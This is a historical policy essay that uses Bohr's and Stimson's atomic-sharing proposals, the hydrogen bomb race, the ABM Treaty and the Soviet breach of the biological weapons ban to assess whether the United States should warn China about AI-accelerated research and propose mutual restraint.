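Supporters of disclosure expect China's leaders to find out that AI is speeding up American research, just as Stalin found out about the bomb. They would prefer that Washington tell China directly and propose that both countries hold back.

### What the argument needs

The argument requires both states to be in danger. An AI system that its makers could not control would threaten people in both China and America, whichever country built it. But AI acceleration also threatens the weaker state with domination, a danger the stronger state does not share. A Chinese official could fully believe an American warning and still conclude that the American lead was the bigger threat.

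The rival also has to recognise the shared danger. A warning without evidence or an offer does little to persuade a government that suspects a trick. Experiments that Chinese engineers could repeat on their own models would do more.

Each state must prefer joint restraint to a joint race. Anyone who takes the danger seriously will probably grant this, but it isn't enough, because a state may like best of all to race while the other holds back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that joint restraint is worth 10 to each state, a joint race is worth 1, and holding back alone is worth −5. A state that sees no danger might value racing alone at 15, and it will race whatever it expects the other to do. A state that sees enough danger to value racing alone at only 8 will hold back if

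$$10r - 5(1-r) > 8r + 1(1-r)$$

where *r* is the chance it gives to the other state holding back. That works out at *r* above 0.75. If stronger evidence of danger cuts the value of racing alone to 5, *r* only has to exceed about 0.55. Good evidence can therefore make up for some missing trust.

Trust must be backed by some way to check whether the other side is complying. One objection is that these checks may expose secrets, a problem called the transparency-security tradeoff. A warning does not provide any checks, but a technical briefing could begin to develop them by showing how one government measures research speed.

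Finally, the argument requires that telling the rival early earns trust that telling it later cannot. Such trust is the only thing a warning can provide by itself, and only if it comes early enough. Sceptics can reply that a change of leader or a dispute over Taiwan would destroy that trust. Early evidence is also weaker, so a government that speaks too soon may raise a false alarm and be ignored the next time.

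### Bohr's proposal

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr was the first to make this argument in full, about the atomic bomb. He escaped from German-occupied Denmark in 1943, joined the British bomb team and visited Los Alamos. He spent much of 1944 trying to persuade Churchill and Roosevelt to talk to Stalin before the bomb was ready.

Bohr set out his reasoning in a memorandum of 3 July 1944, which he later quoted in an open letter to the United Nations (reproduced by the Nuclear Museum). He expected the American and British lead to be temporary because other countries also had good physicists. He warned that without an agreement to control the new materials, a lasting threat to everyone could outweigh any advantage from the lead. Controls would require governments to be far more open about their industry and weapons than they had ever been. But Bohr thought that the shared threat offered "quite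 unique opportunities to bridge international divergences", and that early consultation among the wartime allies could build the necessary confidence.

Bohr proposed that the Americans and British tell the Soviet government that the atomic bomb was coming and ask what kind of control it would accept, without handing over designs at the start. He argued that governments could judge one another's sincerity only after they began discussing what each would concede. Washington would therefore have learned something even from a refusal, at a time when it could not yet threaten anyone with a bomb.

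According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Bohr knew how little Communist leaders cared for the truth. He understood that openness would be out of character for Stalin's Soviet Union, so he wanted to consult its government very early. He also suspected that Soviet scientists had guessed what was going on, especially after the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa wrote to invite him to settle in Moscow.

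### The refusal at Hyde Park

Some British officials agreed with Bohr. In March 1944 Sir John Anderson, the minister who ran the British side of the project, suggested telling the Soviet government only that the weapon was coming and inviting it to help plan international control. Churchill refused. Hymans (2009), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, shows how tightly he restricted discussion. When Anderson asked him to tell more ministers about the project, Churchill wrote in the margin, "What can they do about it?" A year later his science adviser, Lord Cherwell, told him that the Americans would surely make some proposal about an arms race before they used the bomb. They made none, and secrecy had left almost nobody in London who knew enough to object.

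Bohr saw Churchill on 16 May 1944. Churchill spent much of the meeting arguing with Cherwell, and Bohr never managed to make his case. He tried again six days later in *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944), which described the progress of the American work and warned that the weapon would change relations between countries. Roosevelt gave him a much friendlier hearing on 26 August, and Bohr came away believing that the president might approach Stalin.

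On 18 September, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, Roosevelt and Churchill signed a secret note, the *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944). In it they rejected "the suggestion that the world should be informed" about the bomb with a view to international control, and ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians.

Bohr had suggested only a private talk with one ally. In the note, the two leaders rejected a public announcement and did not discuss his narrower idea, which they would probably have refused as well because they worried about leaks to Moscow. Bernstein (1975), in *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945*, argues that Roosevelt's secrecy had been aimed at the Soviet Union as well as Germany all along.

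Bohr's proposal to share information looked bad because it first reached Roosevelt through an unauthorised leak. Bohr had chosen as his messenger Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who was not supposed to know about the bomb. Four days after the Hyde Park note, Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, that Frankfurter had come to him worried about how governments would handle the project after the war. Bush (1944) recorded in *Bush's Memo of Conference* that the president had apparently pretended not to know what Frankfurter meant.

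In June 1945 a committee of scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, asked the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a Japanese city. Leo Szilard, Eugene Rabinowitch and Glenn Seaborg helped draft the committee's report, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011). The Franck Report warned that, without an effective agreement, a nuclear arms race would begin in earnest by the morning after the first demonstration. It also argued that other countries would hardly trust a government that had secretly built such a weapon, used it without warning, and then proposed to ban it.

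A demonstration of the bomb would have revealed more than the private disclosure Bohr proposed. It would have proved to Stalin that the bomb worked, as Hiroshima did. Sparing a city might have made the Americans easier to trust, but it probably would not have made Stalin feel less urgency about building his own bomb.

### Stimson changes his mind

Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, was at first cautious about sharing the atomic discovery. In July 1945 he gave Truman a paper in which he asked whether any system of control could make sharing safe before the Soviet Union granted its citizens more freedom. He had changed his mind by 11 September, when he explained in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (Stimson, 1945) that the Soviets would resent a demand for internal change so much that it would make an agreement less likely.

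Stimson thought the Soviet Union would need four to twenty years to get the bomb. The exact date mattered less to him than whether the Soviets would be willing partners by then. If Americans went on negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", he wrote, the Soviets would grow more suspicious and work harder to build a bomb. He admitted that his plan gambled on Soviet good faith and might help them get one a little sooner, but he judged that the smaller risk.

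Stimson proposed that the United States stop making and improving bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to do the same. It would also lock away its existing bombs if all three countries promised never to use one without the others' consent. And the three might share what they learned about peaceful uses of atomic energy. Patterson, his deputy and successor, pointed out in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* that none of this involved revealing how to make a bomb.

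Stimson insisted above all that the offer should go straight to Moscow as an American proposal with British backing. He expected the Soviets to ignore any proposal that came from a conference of many small countries or followed a series of threats. His plan's great weakness was its lack of inspections. He wrote that the surest way to make a man trustworthy was to trust him, but it is risky to apply that rule to a police state that can't be monitored.

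Secretary of State James Byrnes wanted to do the opposite. He went to a foreign ministers' meeting in London that September expecting the bomb to make the Soviets easier to deal with. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, he joked to Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, at a reception that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if the stalling went on. In OSTI's account, Molotov asked Byrnes whether he had one in his side pocket. The conference made little progress, and Byrnes came home disillusioned with the bomb as a bargaining tool. That supports Stimson's warning, though Molotov may have been especially stubborn to show that the bomb did not frighten him.

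### Forrestal's case for waiting

Truman put Stimson's idea to his cabinet on 21 September. The brief notes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945) show seven people agreeing with Stimson, one of whom wanted to postpone any decision for six months, and three opposing him. OSTI calls the cabinet unenthusiastic, which fits the discussion better than the count. Chace's *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (1996) describes how the discussion drifted from how to approach Moscow to whether to "give" the Soviets the bomb, which Stimson had not proposed.

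Fred Vinson, the treasury secretary, asked whether the United States would give everything and receive nothing. He recalled that the country had scrapped warships after the First World War and then remained complacent until Japan attacked.

James Forrestal, the navy secretary, made the fullest case against Stimson. He argued that the bomb belonged to the American people, so officials had no right to give it away without their approval. Polls that month found about 70% of the public against sharing atomic secrets. He also thought the Soviet Union had not earned such trust. Pocketmags' *Banking on the Cold War* quotes him as doubting that Americans "should endeavor to buy their understanding and sympathy" without longer experience with them. He compared the idea to the attempt to appease Hitler.

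Forrestal mixed this with a crude claim that Russians, like the Japanese, were "essentially Oriental in their thinking", but his argument does not need it. Stalin ran a police state and had made a pact with Hitler in 1939, and a government can reasonably ask for good conduct before it offers a concession. Forrestal advised Truman in writing to wait or, failing that, to take the question to the UN Security Council, according to Nonproarchive's *Pages 67-68 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023). Such patience makes sense because a government that waits can still disclose a secret later, whereas disclosure cannot be undone.

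Stimson's side doubted that the offer would be as effective a year later. Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, wrote to Truman that the Soviets must already see the joint American, British and Canadian project as a combination against them, and that a government so conscious of power would work as hard as it could to recover the power it had lost. He added that if the United States declared itself trustee of the bomb for the whole world, the Soviets would take this to mean that they were shut out. The two sides disagreed mainly about the effect of delay, which Forrestal expected to bring better evidence about Soviet behaviour and Acheson expected to make that behaviour worse.

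The public soon heard a different account. *Atomic Bomb*, a New Zealand newspaper report in Papers Past, repeated a *New York Times* story that the cabinet had discussed a proposal by Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace to reveal the secret of the bomb to Russia. Acheson then took care to tell Truman that talks need not disclose much beyond what the government had already published. A president who offered China a briefing on AI acceleration could expect similar headlines, even if the briefing revealed little.

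### From a direct offer to the Baruch Plan

Truman told Stimson that "we must take Russia into our confidence", but he never made the direct offer. On 3 October he asked Congress to support international arrangements for renouncing the bomb, and named Britain and Canada as the countries to talk to first. Five days later he told reporters that the United States would not share its engineering knowledge. The Wilson Center's *TASS Digest Mexican Press about Byrnes Statement etc* contains the Soviet news agency's summary of the American reaction, including a Washington newspaper's prediction that the Russians would now work on a bomb "with redoubled energy". Officials in Moscow could read this summary, though since August they had needed no prompting to work harder on a bomb.

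In November Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers adopted a plan by Bush to work through the United Nations, the route Stimson had warned against. Byrnes liked it partly because it put off dealing with Moscow on matters of substance. Groves and Bush also suggested that the United States show good will by storing its bomb material in a form that would take time to turn into weapons. Inspectors could later check that nobody had diverted it. Truman did not announce any such step. In December the Soviets readily accepted a UN commission on atomic energy. They gave up very little by agreeing, because they did so on the condition that the commission answer to the Security Council, where they had a veto.

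Acheson and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, then led the work on an American plan. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, was its main scientific author. Their report of March 1946 proposed an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous stage of atomic work. This would have made cheating much easier to recognise. Since no country could legally operate a uranium mine, an inspector who found one doing so would not need to learn what the uranium was for, but no rule this simple is available for AI.

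The plan left a long gap before the authority was fully operating. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* discusses that period, when the United States would still have bombs and most of the knowledge. Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the American proposal, made the terms harder for Stalin to accept. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that punishment for violators must be certain and that no country should be able to veto it. The Americans would give up their bombs only after the controls were working.

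Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a proposal that all countries ban the bomb first and destroy existing ones within three months. It included no inspections to catch cheats. Truman refused to "throw away our gun" until he was sure that nobody else could arm. Each government wanted the other to give up its protection first. That July, during the talks, the United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll. On 30 December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further against a Soviet veto.

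### Whether candour would have changed Stalin's course

The Baruch Plan failed, but Bohr's and Stimson's proposals were never tried. Baruch presented his plan in public to a dozen governments, after the United States had destroyed two cities with atomic bombs and while it was making more. The Soviet refusal is therefore poor evidence of how Stalin would have answered a private message in 1944.

Soviet records make it hard to believe Chace's view that Washington and Moscow might well have reached an agreement if Truman had followed Stimson and Acheson. Stalin did not wait for the outcome of the talks. He had ordered his crash programme three weeks before Stimson wrote his memorandum. On 25 January 1946, months before Baruch spoke, Stalin told Kurchatov to work on a grand Russian scale, according to Kurchatov's notes of their meeting. The first Soviet reactor started up on Christmas Day that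 year, five days before the commission's vote.

Stimson's offer also had a fault that greater candour would not have fixed. If both countries had stopped work in September 1945, only the United States would have known how to build a bomb. A promise to lock the American bombs away would have done little to change that. A leading state that proposes an equal pause in AI research has the same problem, since the pause preserves its lead. The rival may want compensation, or permission to catch up partway before both stop.

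Bohr's proposal to tell Stalin about the bomb had better prospects. In the summer of 1944 the Soviet project was still small, so Stalin had no crash programme to give up. The Americans would have revealed little, because his spies were already reporting on the bomb. He would mostly have learned that his allies were willing to discuss it. But if Holloway is right that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway, telling him in 1944 would not have prevented the arms race.

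Stalin wanted a bomb to protect himself from a country that already had one. A state that built an AI system it could not control would not gain that protection. Restraint could therefore be easier to agree on for AI than for the bomb, but only if China's leaders came to believe that control was the real problem. A warning alone gives them little reason to believe that.

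## Whether rivals answered in kind: the hydrogen bomb, missile defence and biological weapons

Soviet leaders never received the offer that Bohr and Stimson recommended, but they responded to three later American messages about dangerous weapons. Truman announced in 1950 that the United States was working on a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union built its own. Lyndon Johnson's government told the Soviet premier in 1967 that missile defences would feed the arms race, and the Soviet Union later agreed to limit them. Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed a ban on them that it then broke in secret. The lessons for disclosure depend on what Soviet leaders believed when they heard each message and what they would have done without it.

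### The offer that Fermi and Rabi wanted to make

An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to make light atoms fuse, and adding fuel makes the explosion larger. In the autumn of 1949 nobody knew how to build one. But the Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, and some American officials and physicists wanted a crash programme to stay ahead.

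The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, considered the proposal to develop a hydrogen bomb on 29 and 30 October. It thought a determined effort would have a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, probably with some hundreds of times the explosive effect of existing bombs. All eight members present hoped that the world could avoid developing it. They advised the government to declassify enough information to explain this position publicly. The statement would describe the destruction the weapon could cause and could name deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the main fuel. It would leave out how to ignite the fuel and the expected role of tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen.

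The committee members disagreed about what to promise. Six of them, including the chairman, Robert Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the hydrogen bomb. They argued that people would be far better off if nobody demonstrated that it was possible. They did not expect American work on the bomb to deter the Soviets from building one, and they thought the United States could answer an attack with its existing atomic bombs. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the president to call the weapon wrong on ethical grounds and invite other countries to pledge not to develop it. They considered it highly probable that the United States could detect another country's test, even without inspectors.

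McGeorge Bundy, who later served Presidents Kennedy and Johnson as national security adviser, describes in The New York Review of Books how this idea disappeared. Truman appointed three senior officials to advise him, but their staff produced no study of it, and there is no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to explain it further. Secrecy also hurt its chances. The committee's scientists had agreed not to discuss their advice, but supporters of the hydrogen bomb lobbied Congress and the Pentagon. Even George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, did not know how many atomic bombs his country had.

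On 31 January 1950 the three advisers met Truman for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, and when they nodded, he said the United States had no choice. In a deliberately dull public announcement the same day, he said he had told the commission to "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. Moscow therefore learned what the United States intended to do, but received no account of the danger and no invitation to discuss it.

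### How Moscow responded to the announcement

Goncharov, who was a physicist at the first Soviet weapons laboratory, reconstructs the Soviet response in *The Race Accelerates* from archives that foreign scholars cannot use. Within four days of Truman's decision, the committee that ran the Soviet atomic project met to discuss progress on a hydrogen bomb. On 26 February the government ordered work on two designs, aiming for a finished bomb in 1954. Andrei Sakharov's design, the Layer Cake, surrounded an atomic bomb with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel. The Tube was a long cylinder of deuterium that resembled an early American idea. The government also ordered tritium production, and in the spring Sakharov and his teacher Igor Tamm moved to the secret laboratory.

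The Soviet Union already had a hydrogen bomb project, so Truman did not start the race, although these dates make it look as though he did. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* traces the project to 1945, when spies' reports on American ideas reached Moscow and a London newspaper quoted a physicist as saying that a bomb a hundred times more powerful was now possible. Beria sent a Soviet physicist to Copenhagen to ask Niels Bohr about it, and Bohr said he thought such a weapon unreal. His answer encouraged the project's leaders to concentrate on the atomic bomb, but it did not persuade them to dismiss the reports.

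In March 1948 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American hydrogen bomb design. Stalin received a translation in April, and in June, more than a year and a half before Truman's announcement, the Soviet government ordered its scientists to find out whether such a bomb would work. According to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, Soviet leaders took the detail in Fuchs's material as proof of an intensive American effort, but the American work had never had a high priority and had produced nothing practical. Moscow overestimated the programme because of stolen secrets, much as Americans later misjudged Soviet missiles because they lacked information. If Stalin had believed it, an honest American statement in 1948 would have alarmed him less than the documents did.

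Truman's announcement probably sped up a Soviet programme whose direction Stalin had already chosen. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* includes the announcement among the American actions that made the Soviet effort more urgent. But both designs in the February order were more than a year old. Some acceleration would also have come anyway, because the successful atomic test of August 1949 had just freed scientists for other work.

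### The test that advisers wanted to postpone

By 1952 American designers had found a method for building a hydrogen bomb that looked likely to work, and they planned to test it in the Pacific on 1 November. A State Department panel on disarmament, chaired by Oppenheimer with Bundy as secretary, argued for postponing the test. Its members feared that a test would spur the Soviet Union on and that Soviet scientists might learn something from the fallout. They also argued that a delay would give the next president, to be elected three days after the planned test, a chance to ask Moscow to agree that neither side would test.

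Vannevar Bush, a member of the panel, made a similar case to Acheson, by then secretary of state. According to Bundy, Acheson would not try to change a plan with so much technical and political momentum. Nobody asked Truman to delay the test for the sake of an agreement. When some suggested waiting until after the election, Truman objected to letting politics affect national security.

The device, code-named Mike, exploded with the force of about ten million tons of TNT. On 2 December Beria wrote to Kurchatov that the Americans had apparently conducted tests of this kind and that the laboratory had to "marshal every effort" to complete its own bomb. A year earlier the government had set March 1953 for the first test of the Layer Cake, and Beria did not bring that date forward. The laboratory missed it by five months. The Layer Cake exploded on 12 August 1953 with the force of about 400,000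 tons of TNT.

Supporters of Truman's decision stressed how little time separated the American and Soviet tests. Lewis Strauss, who had first proposed the crash programme, thought the president had acted just in time. But *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes the 1953 Layer Cake as a big boosted fission bomb (an atomic bomb that gets extra power from some fusion). By that account, the Soviets first tested a design comparable to Mike in November 1955, three years after the Americans. Goncharov gives the Layer Cake more credit, treating it as the first deliverable prototype of a hydrogen bomb, since Mike was far too big to be a weapon.

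An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists maintains that American tests gave other countries essential information for copying the bomb, because the debris contained clues to its design. But Holloway reports that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from the Mike test. The timetable supports him, because they would hardly have persisted with their Tube design until the end of 1953 if they had worked out the American design from the debris.

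The Soviet scientists did learn something from the next American test series. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded an even larger device, code-named Bravo. The Soviets had just proved that the Tube could not work and had made little headway with a bigger Layer Cake. According to Goncharov, they realised from accounts of Bravo that the Americans had found an effective method. It could not be a version of either design they knew, so they concentrated on the remaining possibility, a two-stage bomb. Within about two months they realised that radiation from an atomic bomb could compress a separate charge of fusion fuel. They tested a bomb built this way on 22 November 1955.

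This is the clearest example in the hydrogen bomb's history of news about feasibility helping a rival. The Americans did not have to reveal the method, because experts who had already ruled out several approaches could use the fact of success to choose the next one. Chinese AI researchers who had tried and failed to automate some part of their work might benefit in the same way from a confirmed American success, even if the announcement gave no technical details.

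### Bundy's missed chance and Sakharov's answer

Bundy believed the United States had missed a great opportunity for arms control. He thought the Fermi-Rabi pledge needed only a little drafting to become a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. Each side could have monitored such a ban from outside the other's territory, using the methods that had detected the Soviet atomic test in 1949. Theoretical research could have continued, because nobody could be sure of having a hydrogen bomb without testing it. The governments had to agree before the first test, when neither had anything to give up.

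Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have accepted, and he thought Truman made the right decision on the evidence his advisers gave him. But he complained that they had presented a choice between building the bomb and renouncing it unilaterally. Bundy had some personal stake in the argument. He had worked with Oppenheimer on nuclear advice for the incoming Eisenhower administration, as the Los Angeles Times (1988) notes. But he also criticised Oppenheimer's sweeping opposition as logically weak and politically unattractive.

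Sakharov, who later became a dissident and won the Nobel Peace Prize, had inside knowledge of the Soviet side. In a passage of his memoirs reproduced by EncycloSearch, he wrote that Moscow would have seen any American decision to give up the hydrogen bomb, even temporarily, "either as a clever feint, or as the manifestation of stupidity". In both cases, he believed, Soviet leaders would have responded the same way, by avoiding the supposed trap and exploiting the Americans' mistake. The American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* adds that Soviet leaders needed no persuading to build the bomb. Sakharov himself needed little persuading, and recalled that his position in those years was practically a mirror image of Edward Teller's, the bomb's leading American advocate.

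Sakharov was a young physicist in 1950 and had no part in Stalin's decisions, so this is an informed guess. It fits the record well, since the Soviet project was already under way and nobody has found any sign of hesitation. It counts heavily against the position of the committee's majority, who wanted the United States to renounce the weapon whatever the Soviets did. Acheson could not understand why they expected Stalin to follow the American example, and Bundy concedes that they never gave solid reasons.

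The objection is weaker against Fermi and Rabi's proposal. If Stalin had taken an American pledge as a sign of stupidity, he could have exploited it only by testing a bomb, and the Americans would probably have detected the test and resumed their own work. The physicist Herbert York later compared the two programmes and concluded that even if the Americans had done nothing until the first Soviet test, they would have had time to catch up while their much larger stock of atomic bombs protected them. Bundy accepts York's technical reasoning but doubts that any president could have survived the political damage.

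So the offer would have carried little risk and would probably have failed. Stalin might have rejected it, or signed and prepared in secret for a sudden test. Washington would have learned something even from a refusal, as Bohr had argued about the atomic bomb. A comparable offer on AI acceleration would be riskier, because training and using a more capable model produces nothing like an explosion that a rival could detect. A state that honoured the pledge might not discover the other's cheating until it was well behind.

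### McNamara's warning at Glassboro

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was building a missile defence system around Moscow. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought that such systems would make both countries less safe. A state that fears its missiles will no longer get through can build more of them, usually for less than the defence costs. Suppose, with invented prices, that a warhead costs 1 and an interceptor that can stop it costs 2. If one state spends 200 on 100 interceptors and its rival spends 100 on 100 more warheads, as many warheads get through as before and both states have wasted their money. If any of the interceptors fail, more warheads get through than before.

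President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. At lunch on the first day, Johnson asked McNamara to explain the danger of missile defences. McNamara told Kosygin that the United States would have to respond to Soviet defences by expanding its offensive forces, and that both countries should agree to limit their defences. McNamara later recalled that Kosygin became angry and replied that defence was moral and attack immoral. Kosygin had said publicly in London that February that a system for stopping missiles was not a cause of the arms race.

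This was much closer to the disclosure that some people now recommend on AI than anything Truman told Stalin was. The Americans explained a danger in person, gave their reasoning, and proposed mutual restraint. Kosygin rejected the proposal, and he had several reasons to. More than 20 million Soviet citizens had died in the Second World War, so a Soviet premier could hardly welcome advice to leave cities undefended. The Soviet Union also had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, and a limit on defences alone would have preserved that disadvantage. Finally, Kosygin shared power with other leaders and could not have changed Soviet policy on the spot.

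Soviet weapons scientists reached McNamara's conclusion independently. Sakharov and his colleagues studied missile defence between 1965 and 1967, and the American physicist Sidney Drell quotes Sakharov's summary of the study in *Andrei Sakharov and the Nuclear Danger*. They found that a country with comparable resources could always defeat a missile defence for considerably less than the defence cost, and that deploying one could upset the strategic balance. If both countries had powerful defences, each would need more nuclear weapons to be sure of destroying the other.

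In July 1967, a month after Glassboro, Sakharov wrote privately to the Soviet leadership and urged it to accept the American proposal. He asked permission to make the argument in a newspaper, and the authorities refused. He thought that the Soviet leaders of 1950 would have treated American restraint on the hydrogen bomb as a trick, but he advised their successors in 1967 to take the Americans at their word. By then he had done the calculations himself, and the Americans were proposing a limit on both sides.

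### Why the Soviet Union changed its mind

On 27 June 1968, a year after Glassboro, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, announced that his government was ready to discuss limits on offensive and defensive missiles. The invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the talks, which opened in November 1969. In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It barred each country from building a defence of its whole territory but allowed it two defended areas, with no more than 100 interceptors in each. In 1974 they reduced the limit to one area.

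Soviet policy ended up roughly where McNamara had wanted it, but the warning may not have been the cause. At least three other things changed between 1967 and 1972, and any one of them might have been enough to explain the shift.

The Soviets finished only about half of the launchers they had planned for the Moscow system. Its designers had expected to face single warheads, but the United States was developing missiles that carried several, each aimed at a different target. Soviet leaders may have given up a wider defence because it was expensive and would not work. If so, the treaty let them get something in return for a decision they would have made anyway.

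The United States had also begun a missile defence. In September 1967 McNamara argued for most of a speech against defending the country from a Soviet attack, then ended by announcing a light system called Sentinel to defend against a possible Chinese one. The Senate voted money for Sentinel on 24 June 1968, three days before Gromyko's announcement. Nixon later defended a revised version, Safeguard, partly as a bargaining chip. Three days is too short for a government to reverse a major policy, so the vote was probably not decisive. But Soviet officials had watched the American programme for nine months and had good reason to fear competing with American electronics.

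Finally, the Soviet Union was catching up in offensive missiles. By the end of the decade it had about as many land-based missiles as the United States, so an agreement would no longer keep it in second place, as Stimson's 1945 plan would have.

The warning most likely helped by giving both governments a common way to think about the problem. Kosygin's angry reaction shows that McNamara did not persuade him at the time. But Soviet specialists could check the American reasoning against their own work, and American scientists had been arguing the point with them at international meetings since 1964. When cost, failure and American competition gave Soviet leaders reasons to reconsider, they already had an explanation and a proposal to draw on. Nobody can cleanly separate these causes, and a sceptic could reasonably say that the American programme influenced Soviet leaders more than the argument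 did.

The two countries could also check each other's compliance. Interceptor sites and their huge radars are easy to photograph from space, and each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that was not yet working. The treaty did not allow a radar there, so this was a serious violation, which the Soviet government admitted in 1989.

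The two countries held back only on what they had agreed to limit. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and both countries added thousands of warheads in the following decade. A future agreement on AI could have the same weakness if it limited one measure, such as the size of data centres, but not improvements in algorithms.

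### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and do only defensive research. Three months later he added toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The United States was giving up weapons that its government did not value highly. Nixon's advisers regarded them as unreliable on a battlefield and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons, and worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

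Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union, which was roughly what the majority of the General Advisory Committee had wanted Truman to do with the hydrogen bomb. At first his example seemed to work. The Soviet Union had insisted on dealing with chemical and biological weapons together, but in 1971 it agreed to a separate ban on biological ones. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention as soon as the treaty opened for signature in April 1972. The convention provided for no inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

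Soviet leaders then secretly enlarged their programme. In 1973 they approved a new network of laboratories and factories, later known as Biopreparat, which did military work behind a civilian front. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992.

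Soviet scientists had their own reasons to want the expansion. Researchers in the West had just learned how to transfer genes between organisms, and Soviet biology was far behind after decades of political interference. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biochemist, won the leadership's support for molecular biology by stressing its military uses. He used a foreign advance to get money for his field, as Korolev had done for his satellite. The Soviet Union had also worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, long before Nixon gave up the American ones.

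Ken Alibek, who rose to second in command of Biopreparat and later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon and assumed the Americans had hidden their programme more carefully. Sakharov would have predicted the same distrust if the Americans had held back on the hydrogen bomb. But Alibek joined the work in 1975, so he can report what its staff believed but not why the Politburo approved the expansion two years earlier. Officials who wanted to justify breaking a treaty also had good reason to tell their staff that the Americans were doing the same.

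### Whether American lies encouraged the Soviet expansion

Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat who took part in the missile talks, offered another explanation in 2000. He claimed that American intelligence had used double agents to convince Moscow that the United States was continuing biological weapons work in secret. The deception would have been meant to make the Soviets waste money, but Garthoff suggested that it might instead have helped persuade them to expand a real and dangerous programme. If he was right, the Soviets believed the false information from the double agents over the American government's true public statements that it had stopped this work.

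There are good reasons to doubt that the false reports were decisive. The Soviet programme was decades old, its military managers did not need American encouragement, and the biologists wanted money. No known Soviet document shows that the leadership relied on the reports when it approved the expansion. The best-documented American deception of the period, which US Army sergeant Joseph Cassidy passed to Soviet military intelligence, concerned nerve gas rather than biological weapons. Suspicious Soviet officials might also have assumed that the Americans were cheating even if no double agent had told them so.

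Still, Garthoff's claim is plausible as a contributing cause, since false reports from a trusted source would have strengthened whoever was already arguing for expansion. Those people later had a little real evidence to use as well. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order to destroy such stocks. The amount was militarily trivial, and the disclosure came too late to affect the 1973 decision, but it showed that the president could not guarantee that his whole government had obeyed him.

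A government planning to warn China about AI acceleration would need to ensure its intelligence services were not exaggerating or disguising American progress at the same time. This is a practical concern because Mahnken's strategy of selective disclosure involves giving such misleading hints in other areas of defence. Chinese officials who discovered one false report would have a reason to reject the honest warning.

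The American renunciation of biological weapons did not provoke the Soviet programme in any obvious way, and keeping the stocks would probably not have made Moscow stop. But it did not produce Soviet restraint, and a state that breaks a ban while its rival keeps to it may gain more than it would in an open race. Washington could tolerate that risk because it still had nuclear weapons. A state that slowed its AI research while a rival secretly continued might have no such protection.

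### What separated the treaty that held from the others

The Soviet Union cut back its plans only in missile defence. In that case, its own experts could confirm the danger, its leaders could see whether the Americans were complying, and the two governments had several years after an angry lunch meeting to reach a treaty. By the end, Soviet leaders could also attribute American restraint to self-interest, since the United States would save money too, without having to believe in anyone's goodwill.

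AI acceleration combines features of all three cases. Chinese engineers could test some evidence of danger on their own models, as Sakharov's group did with missile defence. Compliance would be harder to check, as it was with biological weapons, because data centres have ordinary uses, as did vaccine factories that could also make anthrax. If the lead is a matter of months, the time available may be closer to the four months between Truman's announcement of the Soviet atomic test and his decision on the hydrogen bomb than to the five years between Glassboro and the treaty.

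| | Hydrogen bomb | Missile defence | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared danger** | Real, but Stalin feared an American monopoly more | Soviet experts confirmed that defences would feed the race | Limited, since Soviet leaders still saw military value in the weapons |
| **Means of checking** | Good for tests, poor for research | Satellites could see radars and launch sites | Almost none, and the convention had no inspections |
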